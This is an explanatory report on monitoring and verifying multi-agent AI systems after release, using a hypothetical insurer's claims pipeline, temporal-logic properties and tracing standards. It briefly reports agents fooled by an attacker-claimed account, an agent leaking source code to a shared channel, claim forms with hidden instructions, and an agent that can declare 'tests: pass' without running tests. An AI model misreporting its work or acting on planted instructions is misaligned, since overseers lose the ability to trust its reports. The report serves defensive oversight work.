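# Monitoring and verifying multi-agent AI systems after release: what deployers can check and what they need from providers

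## What a deployer has to check, and why testing before release is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop. The model plans a step towards a task, the software uses a tool to carry it out (for example, by querying a database, sending an email or making a payment), and the result goes back to the model so it can plan the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop. Its definition excludes models that answer a single prompt and fixed scripts that call a model at set points.

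A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. The link between them may be a message in ordinary English, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that both can read and write. Copies of one design count as separate agents because each works from its own context. A handoff passes a task, a result or background information from one agent to another. A delegation is a handoff that also passes on authority to act.

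The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system and answers for how it operates. Providers are the firms that supply the deployer with a model, a finished agent or a platform for building agents (the law defines both words more narrowly). A deployer can now buy most of what it needs. Reid and colleagues list Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents and OpenAI Presence among the products on offer, often with the supplier's engineers fitting the agent to the customer's environment. They point out that a firm can acquire agents this way without the expertise to build one.

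### An insurer with five agents and three suppliers

A hypothetical insurer handles 20,000 claims a month with five agents. The intake agent reads what the customer sends and turns it into a claim record. The triage agent decides how urgent and complex the claim is. The policy-lookup agent checks whether the customer's policy covers the loss, the fraud-check agent returns a suspicion score, and the payment agent pays or declines the claim.

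The five agents come from three suppliers. The insurer configured intake and triage on an agent platform rented from supplier A. Its own engineers built policy lookup and payment around a language model from supplier B. The fraud check is a finished product from supplier C. It runs on C's servers, and the insurer can only send it claims and receive scores.

Similar systems are already in use. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes one that went live in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. One of its seven agents plans the work, others check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud, the amount due and data security, and the last writes a summary for a human claims handler, who alone makes the payment decision. Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time but gives no error rate.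 The important difference is that the invented insurer's payment agent pays routine claims without a person approving them.

### Three kinds of property

Monitoring means collecting and examining evidence of how the system behaves in use. Verification is narrower and means deciding, from evidence, whether a stated property of the system holds. A property is a statement that the record of a run can support or refute. "The agents work well together" does not qualify as a property because no record could settle it.

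The properties the insurer has to check fall into three kinds. The first is coordination, meaning that the agents jointly do the task. For example, no claim gets paid unless the policy was in force on the day of the loss and the fraud check covered the final version of the claim. The second is logging, meaning that staff can reconstruct, for any payment, which agent did what, in which order and on what information. The third is boundaries, meaning limits on what each agent may access, do, delegate or communicate with. For instance, the fraud-check agent may read a claim and return a score, but it may not change the bank account that receives the money.

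The three differ in how hard they are to check. Checking a boundary often means looking for a single event, such as a changed account number. Checking coordination is harder because a deployer has to examine how several steps fit together, and each step can look right by itself. Both checks depend on logging, because a deployer can't verify either from an incomplete record.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

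Suppose a customer's pipe bursts on 28 March, her policy starts on 1 April, and she reports the damage on 3 April. The intake agent enters 3 April in the "claim date" field, which is correct if the field means the day of the report. The policy-lookup agent reads the same field as the day of the loss, finds a valid policy and confirms cover. The insurer then pays for damage that happened before the policy started. Both agents would have passed separate tests, because the intake agent copies dates correctly and the policy-lookup agent gives the right answer for the date it receives. The error arises only when they are used together, because they interpret the field differently.

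*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when each of its agents is safe in isolation. The paper calls a system unsafe if any agent requests a program from a forbidden set at any step, and it calls an agent safe in isolation if a system containing only that agent is safe on every input. The proof constructs two families of agents, α and β, whose members are all safe in isolation. Agent *i* of α and agent *j* of β form an unsafe system exactly when *i* equals *j*.

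This existence proof rules out a general guarantee that combining safe agents produces a safe system, but it doesn't show how often commercial agents combine in unsafe ways. The paper also shows that, with *n* agents, a dangerous request must come within *N* to the power *n* steps if it ever comes. If *N* were only 1,000, ruling out such a request would take a run of 1,000 steps for one agent and 10^15 for the insurer's five.

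The evidence on real agents consists mostly of individual cases. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports several involving agents that shared a Discord server. In one, two agents consulted each other about whether to trust an identity, but their agreement added no information because both relied on the Discord account that an attacker claimed to have taken over. In another, an agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began posting source code there to compare with the other copy's. Neither failure would appear in a test of one agent with one user, which the paper says is still the setting of most safety evaluations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, holds that nobody can predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents from single-agent results.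 Deployers should therefore test for behaviour that emerges between agents even where each agent has already passed as safe, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises.

An ordinary firm is perhaps less exposed than these cases suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies, including insurers, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. Where firms did chain agents together, usually only one was active at a time, and it passed the whole of the original context to the next, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The invented insurer's setup is close to this cautious arrangement, but it would become riskier if someone shortened the handoffs to save money or let the triage and fraud-check agents debate a doubtful claim.

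### What a test before release can show

The insurer should test the assembled system for failures between agents. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. However, even a careful test of the whole system has its own difficulties.

One reason testing before release is not enough is that outputs vary. The same agent may succeed on an input one day and fail on it the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 long professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions. They discarded runs that had failed for technical reasons, such as a dead server, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks received scores in more than one category.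 These were hard tasks, and routine claims would probably vary less, but even an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass five trials in a row only about one time in three.

Testing before release is even less likely to catch rare faults. If an error affected one claim in 5,000, a trial on 1,000 claims would have about an 82% chance of missing it entirely, but the error would occur roughly four times a month in live use.

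An agent can also reach the same result through different actions each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, the sequence of actions an agent takes, and warns that varying sequences complicate compliance audits. If an agent looks up the policy before the fraud check in one trial and after it in the next, an auditor cannot approve the process based on either trial. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. It also notes that testers often lack a clear correct answer to compare an output with, and that there is no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough.

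Short tests can also miss failures between agents that take many rounds to develop, as one agent's output becomes another's input and small errors accumulate. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that models get markedly worse at withholding confidential information as an exchange grows longer, so a one-round test understates the risk. Longer tests are more expensive, and testers must also repeat them, because each added agent multiplies the number of possible states and runs that start identically can end differently.

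The components also change after testing. Supplier A replaces the model under its platform, supplier C retunes its fraud score, and the insurer's engineers reword an instruction. If each of the three suppliers ships one update a month, the combination the insurer tested lasts about ten days on average. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers the computing platforms that serve models to agents, includes model updates and altered agent behaviour among the changes whose effects a team has to measure with each new version. It puts the last stage of testing in production because no recorded traffic fully matches live traffic.

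Testing before release is still useful. It catches gross faults with little effort and provides the baseline needed to notice later changes. But it only samples how one version behaves under conditions the tester chose, and the insurer needs to know how the system is handling the claims arriving now.

### How NIST describes monitoring after release

The broadest official treatment of that need comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for federal agency staff, one for a small invited group from universities, industry and civil society, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. In all, about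 200 experts from outside government took part. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters at least partial operation. During that period, they count any measurement of the system and the components that interact with it directly as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. They exclude measurements of the wider economy or society. Their six categories appear below, with examples from the invented insurer.

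| Category | What it asks | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of paid claims that the policy really covered |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Hours in which supplier C's fraud check did not respond |
| Human factors | Are outputs transparent and of good quality for the people who use them? | Whether staff can follow the reason for a refusal |
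| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Claim forms with hidden instructions to the intake agent |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws, standards and rules? | Payments that breach the insurer's approval rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether one group of customers waits longer for its money |

Coordination falls mainly under functionality, and boundaries fall under both security and compliance. Logging has no category of its own but appears among the obstacles to operational monitoring. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle with logs scattered across distributed infrastructure, as they would be in a claims process that runs on four companies' machines.

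The document records gaps, barriers and open questions but prescribes no methods for deployers to follow. Participants repeatedly asked for such guidance, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The literature review includes no papers after June 2025, a month before Allianz's seven agents went live.

### Who governs the agents

What a deployer can check depends heavily on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, as on a marketplace, and each controls only its own agents. In open environments, no authority governs the whole, and an agent may meet others that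 its deployer knows nothing about.

The insurer's five agents fall under singular governance, even though three suppliers are involved. Where a vendor runs an agent or its model, Reid and colleagues regard vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent, and the customer keeps authority over the system. The insurer can therefore disconnect supplier C's fraud check at any time, but it cannot see how the check arrives at a score beyond what C chooses to disclose.

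The setting can also change without any decision by the insurer. When a customer files a claim through an AI browser, she connects an agent that the insurer does not govern. If she has logged in and can be relied on to follow the terms of use, Reid and colleagues would call the arrangement federated, the category in which they place Allianz's claims system. If the form is open to anyone, the insurer's intake agent is already working in an open environment, where the insurer can apply fewer controls itself.

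## Describing the deployed system and stating what must hold

The insurer's first job is to record exactly what is running. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this record. Each profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular configuration in use at a particular firm, rather than a product or a model. A vendor's documents can show what a product is capable of, but the customer's configuration determines what the running copy can access and do. The insurer's policy-lookup and payment agents use the same model from supplier B, but the first only reads policies while the second moves money, so assessing B's model alone cannot establish whether either agent is safe to run.

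The form requires at least the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the credentials, an accountable owner, where the system runs, and when that configuration was in force. The entries for two of the insurer's agents might look like this.

| Field | Payment agent | Fraud-check agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Supplier B's model, fixed to a dated version | Unknown |
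| Software and prompts | The insurer's own code, release 41 | Unknown |
| Tools | Payment system, claim record | Unknown |
| Credentials | May pay up to $2,000 without a person | None on the insurer's systems |
| Where it runs | The insurer's cloud account | Supplier C's servers |
| Owner at the insurer | Head of claims payments | Fraud manager |
| In force since | 2 October | 14 September, the last update C announced |

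The record should include what is unknown. Hsu and colleagues label each material entry to show whether someone measured it, checked it against the running configuration, took it from a signed document or vouched for it by name, and they mark missing information as absent. They also record conflicts. If the insurer's policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's credential permits writing, the profile shows both until somebody tests what the agent can do.

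### The map of permitted interactions

For a system of several agents, Hsu and colleagues also require a record of how the agents connect, how they communicate, which agents may delegate what, and how credentials pass between them. If one agent can call another, the first agent's profile also has to cover what the second may do on its behalf.

The insurer's five agents have 20 possible one-way links between them, and its map permits six. Intake may send the claim record to triage, which may send it on to policy lookup, the fraud check and payment. Policy lookup may send payment its decision on cover, and the fraud check may send payment a score. Only the link from triage to payment passes on authority, because triage decides which claims the payment agent may settle without a person. Any message on the other 14 links, such as one from the fraud check to intake, breaks the rules, so monitoring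 software can flag it without interpreting its content.

The map should also list what the agents can do together. Hsu and colleagues describe systems in which one agent retrieves data, a second builds a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they perform an action that no single agent has permission for. The insurer's intake agent can enter a bank account but can't make payments, and its payment agent can pay only into the account it is given, so the two together can send money to a stranger.

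The insurer also needs to keep old versions of the record, because an auditor has to judge a claim paid in March against the map that applied in March. Hsu and colleagues attach to each profile a list of changes that void it, such as a new delegation path or a model update that could alter tested behaviour. The list works only for changes the insurer makes, hears about or detects.

The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has yet shown that such profiles predict incidents. The first planned trial will test only whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. According to the draft, firms with a mix of old systems may also struggle to list every tool an agent can use.

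### From a wish to a property

To turn a wish such as "the agents work together properly" into a property, the insurer must name events that appear in the trace (the linked record of all steps in one run), state how those events must relate, and say which claims the property covers. Five properties written this way follow.

| No. | Kind | Property | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordination | The payment agent never pays a claim unless the fraud check has scored it and nothing in it has changed since. | Program, every claim |
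| 2 | Coordination | Within 72 hours of accepting a claim, the system pays it, declines it or passes it to a person. | Program, every claim |
| 3 | Logging | Every payment links to a recorded output from each of the other four agents, with the time and the version in use. | Program, every payment |
| 4 | Boundary | No agent changes the bank account on a claim after intake has completed the record. | Program, every claim |
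| 5 | Coordination | The system decides cover wrongly on at most 1% of claims, as judged by a claims handler who reads the original documents. | Person, random sample |

Most of these concern how a decision is reached as well as the decision itself. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking traces against rules about the order of events, illustrates why with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs gave the same correct answer, but in one the agent never retrieved the material it was supposed to consult. Similarly, an insurer that checked only outcomes would not notice that a correctly paid claim had skipped the fraud check until a fraudulent claim skipped it too.

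Checking each step separately isn't enough either. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that assist defence staff, points out that a violation can lie in a sequence of steps, so a filter that inspects one event at a time will miss it. Violations of Property 1 are of this type, because scoring a claim, editing it and paying it are all permitted actions, and only their order makes the payment wrong.

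A precise property is useless if the trace lacks the facts it refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from existing agent-security benchmarks through formal monitors. Its main finding is that the value of this monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. In the burst-pipe case, a rule requiring the policy to be in force on the "claim date" would have allowed the payment, because that field held the day of the report. Property 5 exists because the insurer needs separate fields for the day of the loss and the day of the report, and someone still has to check occasionally that intake fills them in correctly.

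### Two of the properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In it, **G** means "at every point in the trace", **F** means "now or at some later point", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A first attempt at property 1 might use **O**, for "now or at some earlier point":

**G** (pay → **O** scored)

At every point, if the system pays, the fraud check has already scored the claim. But this formula is too weak. Suppose a customer claims $300 and gets a low fraud score, then sends a revised invoice for $1,900, and the payment agent pays the new amount. The formula holds, because a score does exist. The operator **S**, for "since", closes the gap:

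**G** (pay → (¬edit **S** scored))

A payment now requires an earlier score, with no edit between that score and the payment. The $1,900 payment violates this rule, and a program can report the violation as soon as the payment appears in the trace.

Property 2 without its deadline would be:

**G** (accept → **F** decide)

One reasonable-looking requirement is that the system eventually decides every claim it accepts, by paying it, declining it or passing it to a person. No monitor could ever report a violation of this requirement, because it sets no deadline.

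### What an unfinished trace can settle

The reason comes from runtime verification, which studies how to check a running system's trace against a formal property. A monitor has access only to a finite trace, which the system may still extend. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) sets out the standard distinction between safety and liveness properties, which Lamport introduced informally and Alpern and Schneider formalized. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can permanently refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it.

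Property 4 is a safety property because once an agent has changed the account, nothing that happens later can make "no agent changes the account" true. Without a deadline, property 2 is a liveness property. If a claim has waited 40 days, or even 400, the system could still decide it the next day. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) states the general result that no finite prefix can definitively refute a liveness property.

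*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) classes "eventually *s* is reached" among the properties that a finite trace can confirm, since one occurrence of *s* is enough. A finite trace can't confirm a "never" rule. A year of monitoring without a changed account supports the claim that no agent changed one that year, but it doesn't prove that no agent ever will.

Adding a deadline solves the problem with property 2:

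**G** (accept → **F**≤72h decide)

If 72 hours pass without a decision, no later event can repair the violation, so the property has become a safety property. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that all safety properties are monitorable, meaning that from any point, some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. But the monitor needs its own clock, because a stalled claim produces no log entries, and a program that runs only when an entry arrives would never detect the missed deadline.

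An "eventually" requirement can fail once somebody has closed the claim's run. But a stuck claim stays open until a person or a program gives up on it, and giving up after a fixed time is in effect an unwritten deadline.

### Rules for every run and rates from a sample

A program can check properties 1 to 4 on all 20,000 claims a month. Property 5 needs a person to judge each claim, and because it limits a proportion across many claims, no single trace can refute it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes a similar distinction for alarms. A simple temporal formula can express "a drift alarm fires within *k* steps", but limiting the rate of false alarms over a moving window requires a language that also supports arithmetic.

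Suppose the insurer picks 300 of the month's claims at random and a handler finds no wrong decisions on cover. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases checked.

Even if the handler finds no errors in the 300 audited claims, the 1% bound still allows about 200 wrong decisions a month out of 20,000. To lower the bound to 20, the insurer would need 3,000 audits without an error, which at ten minutes each would take 500 hours of a handler's time instead of 50. If the handler finds one error among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or more than 300 claims a month.

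The calculation also assumes that the sample is random, that the handler catches every error and that the system stays the same throughout. If the handler misses one error in five, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. The assumption that the system stays the same is probably the weakest at this insurer. If the combination of components changes every ten days or so, a month's audit covers about three versions, and 100 clean audits of one version only bound its error rate at 3%.

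Sampling therefore suits common errors that are only moderately serious. If a single violation would be serious, as with a changed bank account, the insurer should look for a rule that a program can check on every claim. Hsu and colleagues make a related distinction in their profiles by setting pass-or-fail conditions called "floors". Failing a safety floor blocks the profile, however good the average results are.

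### Completing the protocol and verifying the output

Even a rule that runs on every claim can rest on weak evidence. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) examines firms where agents write software, automated checks run on it and a person approves the result. It distinguishes a coordination contract, which establishes that the agents followed the agreed procedure and reached its end, from a verification contract, which establishes that the output is correct.

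One example is a short program that decides whether an agent has finished. It requires the word "COMPLETE" in the agent's output, no open tasks, and at least two confirmations that the declaration is stable. An agent can meet all three conditions without running a test. In a second example, a later program accepts the work if it contains the text "tests: pass". That text may summarise a real test run, or the agent may have written it without running any tests.

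The insurer could easily build the same fault into its monitor. If a "covered" event means that the policy-lookup agent sent the words "cover confirmed", a rule requiring that event before payment checks only that the agent sent the message. The insurer should instead take the event from the policy database's record of the query and its answer. The agent could still misread the answer, but the monitor would not count a lookup that never took place. The insurer has no similar record for the fraud check, which it cannot observe.

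Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that people can't fill this gap at scale. They say that once decisions arrive much faster than reviewers can understand them, approval becomes a ritual, and that more automated checks make this worse because reviewers look at the check results instead of the work. The insurer would face this pressure, since spending ten minutes on each of 20,000 claims takes more than 3,300 hours a month. However, the paper offers schematic code and no measurements, and its conclusion assumes that a person must approve every decision individually. It lists the alternative of making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions. Property 5 suits that arrangement, since the head of claims can answer for an error rate without having read every claim.

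### Specifications that software can enforce

The record, the map and the properties may go unused if they exist only as documents. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built by engineers at Cisco, that runs agents directly from such a description. A text file declares every agent, model, tool and delegation link before anything runs. The software that executes the agents rejects undeclared tools and blocks undeclared delegations. Before any outward action proceeds, the software applies the relevant policy and records the decision. A refused action therefore leaves an entry in the trace, whereas an ordinary log would show nothing.

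The tests used small applications, mostly with GPT-4o. In the test closest to the insurer's needs, a travel planner with a moderator and three specialist agents ran with four added controls: event recording, a spending cap, a filter on forbidden values and a cut-off after repeated tool failures. On six ordinary queries, no control intervened and the agents took the same steps as they had without the controls. When a query named a forbidden destination, the filter blocked the database call before it ran, and the other three agents continued unaffected. The checks together took 0.12% of the query time.

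That is decent evidence that such controls add little overhead and needn't disturb normal work. But the tests used stored model answers, which kept the agents' decisions the same in both conditions, and the authors assumed that each control was itself correct. They tested four controls, but not a block on undeclared delegation. Everything ran locally, and the software does not yet fully support MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to other agents. With an outside agent like the fraud check, the software could control only what passes between that agent and the rest of the system.

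Another experiment in the same paper shows why properties should refer to completed work. Augé and colleagues gave a single agent 100 reasoning questions under five reasoning styles. When the agent planned first and then executed, it scored 0.999 for answer relevance but only 0.030 for achieving the query's goal. A monitor that checked only relevance would have rated the system almost perfect.

### Coordination as a layer of its own

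*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) argues that firms should specify coordination separately from the agents and from the information the agents can access. The specification has seven parts: the agents and the form of their inputs and outputs, the permitted messages, who decides what, when agents act, how the system combines their outputs, when it stops, and what it does when an agent fails. The paper argues that once these are fixed, a designer could predict, before running a system, how it will tend to fail.

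The paper tested the idea on forecasting. Five arrangements of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the probabilities of 100 events on a prediction market, with identical tools and no web search. They were compared by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A pipeline of three successive stages scored best at 0.153, and agents that had to reach consensus scored worst at 0.181. The market's prices scored 0.152. None of the ten pairwise t-tests between arrangements was significant at the usual 5% level, and the paper estimates that confirming even that consensus does worse would take about 500 events.

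The predictions were also less accurate than the summary suggests. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of the five as upheld, but one of those, on debating agents, held only in part. Another was that consensus would have very low calibration error (relative to the point where the agents converged), but its measured error was the highest of the five. The study used one model and one kind of task, so it doesn't establish that a written specification can predict failures in claims handling.

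One of its cases is still relevant to the insurer, whose claims process is also a pipeline. On a bet about an American football game, four arrangements had no useful evidence and gave a probability of 50%. The pipeline gave 25%, and the event happened. The paper's explanation is that the last stage had to commit once earlier stages had passed it some analysis, however empty.

The seven parts also work as a checklist, whatever their predictive value. The insurer's map covers the agents, the messages and the authority to pay, but omits failures. Suppose supplier C's servers go down and the connecting software fills in a default low score so that claims keep moving. The trace would then contain a "scored" event for each claim, and every payment would satisfy property 1. To prevent this, the insurer must define "scored" as a response received from C's server and state that a claim without one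 goes to a person.

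## Logging agents so that a run can be reconstructed

The insurer's five properties all refer to events in a trace, so the software has to record those events. Suppose a customer claims $1,400 for a fence that a storm blew down. The five agents handle the claim in just over a minute, making 25 model calls, and the payment agent transfers the money. The table shows the record that each step should leave. The principal is the person or department an agent acts for.

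| Field | 1. Intake | 2. Triage | 3. Policy lookup | 4. Fraud check | 5. Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Intake, copy 2 | Triage, copy 1 | Lookup, copy 4 | Unknown | Payment, copy 3 |
| Principal | Claims department | Claims department | Claims department | Fraud manager | Head of claims payments |
| Parent step | None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Input | Form, photos, invoice | Claim record, version 1 | Claim record, version 1 | Claim record, version 1 | Claim record, version 1; outputs of steps 2, 3 and 4 |
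| Output | Claim record, version 1 | Routine claim | Covered | Score of 0.08 | Pay $1,400 |
| Tool call | Create record | None | Query to policy database | Unknown | Bank transfer, with receipt number |
| Authority used | Create claims | Release routine claims | Read policies | Score claims | Pay up to $2,000, delegated in step 2 |
| Model version | As supplier A reports it | As supplier A reports it | Supplier B's dated version | Unknown | Supplier B's dated version |
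| Start time | 10:41:02 | 10:41:20 | 10:41:31 | 10:41:31 | 10:42:07 |

The software around each agent should write these entries, because a model may describe its own actions wrongly. For the fraud check, the insurer's connecting software records the request it sent and the response it received. It enters "unknown" for the rest, since a blank could also mean the logging failed.

### Carrying one identifier through every handoff

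Tracing software would store each column of the table as a span, a record of one operation's start and end and of the operation that called it. Each model call and tool call also gets its own span, nested under the span of the agent that made it. All the spans for one claim share a trace identifier.

That identifier has to stay the same through every handoff. W3C Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, puts it in a `traceparent` header sent with each request. The header contains a version number, a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, the 16-digit identifier of the sender's span, and a set of flags. One flag indicates whether the sender may have recorded the trace. When triage calls payment, the software around triage adds the header. The software around payment keeps the trace identifier, gives its own span a new identifier, and stores the sender's span identifier as the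 parent.

Any link that drops the header splits the trace. If supplier A's platform dropped it between triage and payment, the payment would start a new trace, and a monitor would report that the payment had no fraud score. Writing the claim number into every span gives the insurer a second way to join the pieces. If two agents hand over work through a shared folder, there is no request to carry the header, so the software has to save the trace identifier with the file.

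A span has only one parent, but the payment depended on three earlier outputs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many firms use for tracing, lets a span link to spans other than its parent. The payment span should link to the cover decision and the fraud score.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* propose common names for facts about agents, so that one company's tools can read another's records. The conventions cover about two-thirds of what the insurer needs.

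| What the insurer needs | OpenTelemetry field | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Required when available or applicable |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Required if available; recommended |
| Input and output | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Off unless the user turns them on |
| Tool call | A span for the operation `execute_tool` | Arguments and results off unless the user turns them on |
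| Parent step and time | Part of every span | Always present |
| Principal | None | |
| Authority used | None | |

The response model field is better evidence than the request model field because it records which model answered, not just which one the software asked for. The provider name field can be wrong because, as OpenTelemetry warns, some hosting platforms pass requests on to models from other companies.

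All the fields specific to generative AI are still unstable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's history of the conventions, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 renamed the provider field, and version 1.41 split the span for calling an agent into one type for remote agents and another for agents in the same process. Logging software already using an older version is supposed to stay on it until the user opts into the new one. Supplier A's platform and the insurer's own code could therefore record the same fact under different names, and a rule that searched for one name would miss records that used the other.

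The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. Wang, who writes for a company that sells AI gateways, still advises firms to adopt the conventions, but to pin the version they use and test which fields their software produces.

The larger omission for a multi-agent system is that OpenTelemetry's later version lists no operation for a handoff between agents, though it lists calling an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which software ran. An auditor would also ask who authorised the agent to act and under what limits, and the conventions have no field for either.

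Others have started to fill the gap in incompatible ways. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* includes a span called `gen_ai.handoff` in its example traces, while PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI* puts handoffs under `gen_ai.agent.handoff`. A contributor to OpenTelemetry has proposed a field that would distinguish direct calls from those delegated by another agent. That would help, but an auditor still couldn't tell from its two values, "direct" and "agent", what authority came with the call. For now the insurer has to define its own fields for the principal, the authority and the version of the claim record, and ask supplier A to support them.

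### Logs on several companies' machines

Even with agreed names, the records start out in different places: supplier A's platform, the insurer's cloud account and, for any internal log of the fraud check, supplier C's servers.

Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as the one barrier specific to operational monitoring. Their evidence is thin. It consists of brief remarks at the workshops and related points in three papers, one of them about recording and analysing traces from complex AI systems efficiently. They don't estimate how many firms have the problem or recommend a remedy. Participants also discussed operational monitoring less than most other categories, which may mean that few of them ran such infrastructure. But other workshop remarks suggest the same difficulty. One participant wanted a common layer for security and monitoring across providers, and another complained that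 they couldn't see what third-party applications would do with their data.

The insurer can reduce the fragmentation by exporting every span it can get to one store under its own control. It can also route all model calls through a gateway, a server that forwards each call and logs it. Wang points out that a gateway doesn't see planning, retrieval or tool use inside an application, nor any call that bypasses it, so the insurer still needs logging around each agent. (Joining logs with firms that run their own agents raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

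### Why timestamps are not enough

Suppose the customer corrects her invoice while the agents are working. Supplier C's server receives version 1 of the claim at 10:41:31, the intake agent saves version 2 at 10:41:34, and the fraud score for version 1 comes back at 10:41:35. Sorted by time, the log shows an edit followed by a score, so the formula for property 1 would accept a payment that it should have stopped. This could happen even if all three timestamps were accurate.

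Inaccurate clocks add to the problem. If supplier C's clock ran two seconds fast, a score stamped 10:41:35 would really have come at 10:41:33, before the edit.

Causal ordering does not rely on clocks. Under the relation Leslie Lamport defined in 1978, event *a* happened before event *b* if the same process did *a* first, if *a* sent a message that *b* received, or if a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

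A vector clock lets a program compute this order. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent, and adds one to its own counter at each step. It attaches the list to every message. The receiver compares that list with its own, keeps the larger value in each position, and then adds one to its own counter. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when their lists differ and no counter in *a*'s list is larger than the matching counter in *b*'s.

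If the counters are listed in the order intake, triage, lookup, fraud check and payment, the score in the example has (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and the edit has (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The edit's count is higher for intake and lower for triage, so the two events are concurrent and the score can't have taken the edit into account.

Causal order shows only which events could have influenced others. An agent may receive a message and ignore it, and two agents that share an unlogged folder may influence each other while their events look concurrent. For property 1, the insurer can more simply store the version of the claim in both the score and the payment, then have a program check that the two versions match.

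### A consistent picture of agents running in parallel

Sometimes an investigator needs to know the state of a whole run at one moment, such as how far each agent had got when supplier C's servers failed. No single observer sees the whole run, and by the time a request for one agent's state arrives, another agent's state may have changed. *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas, 2025) therefore proposes reconstructing the state of the run from logs.

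In this design, each agent has a log manager that records every message sent or received and every change of state, such as from executing to suspended or terminated. To reconstruct the state of the run at time *t*, the investigator reads the top agent's log up to *t* and notes which agents it had called. The investigator then does the same for each of those agents, and continues until no new calls appear. For the fence claim, a reconstruction at 10:41:34 might show that triage had finished, the fraud check was working on version 1, and payment had not started.

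The method assumes synchronised clocks. If the clocks can differ by some skew, Biswas extends the called agents' logs to *t* plus that skew. Otherwise, a call made just before *t* could seem never to have arrived if the receiver's clock ran fast.

The longer window can cause the opposite error by including the receipt of a message that the caller sent after *t*. A consistent snapshot never contains a receipt without the matching send, so the investigator should remove any such receipt, along with everything that depended on it and everything the receiving agent did afterwards.

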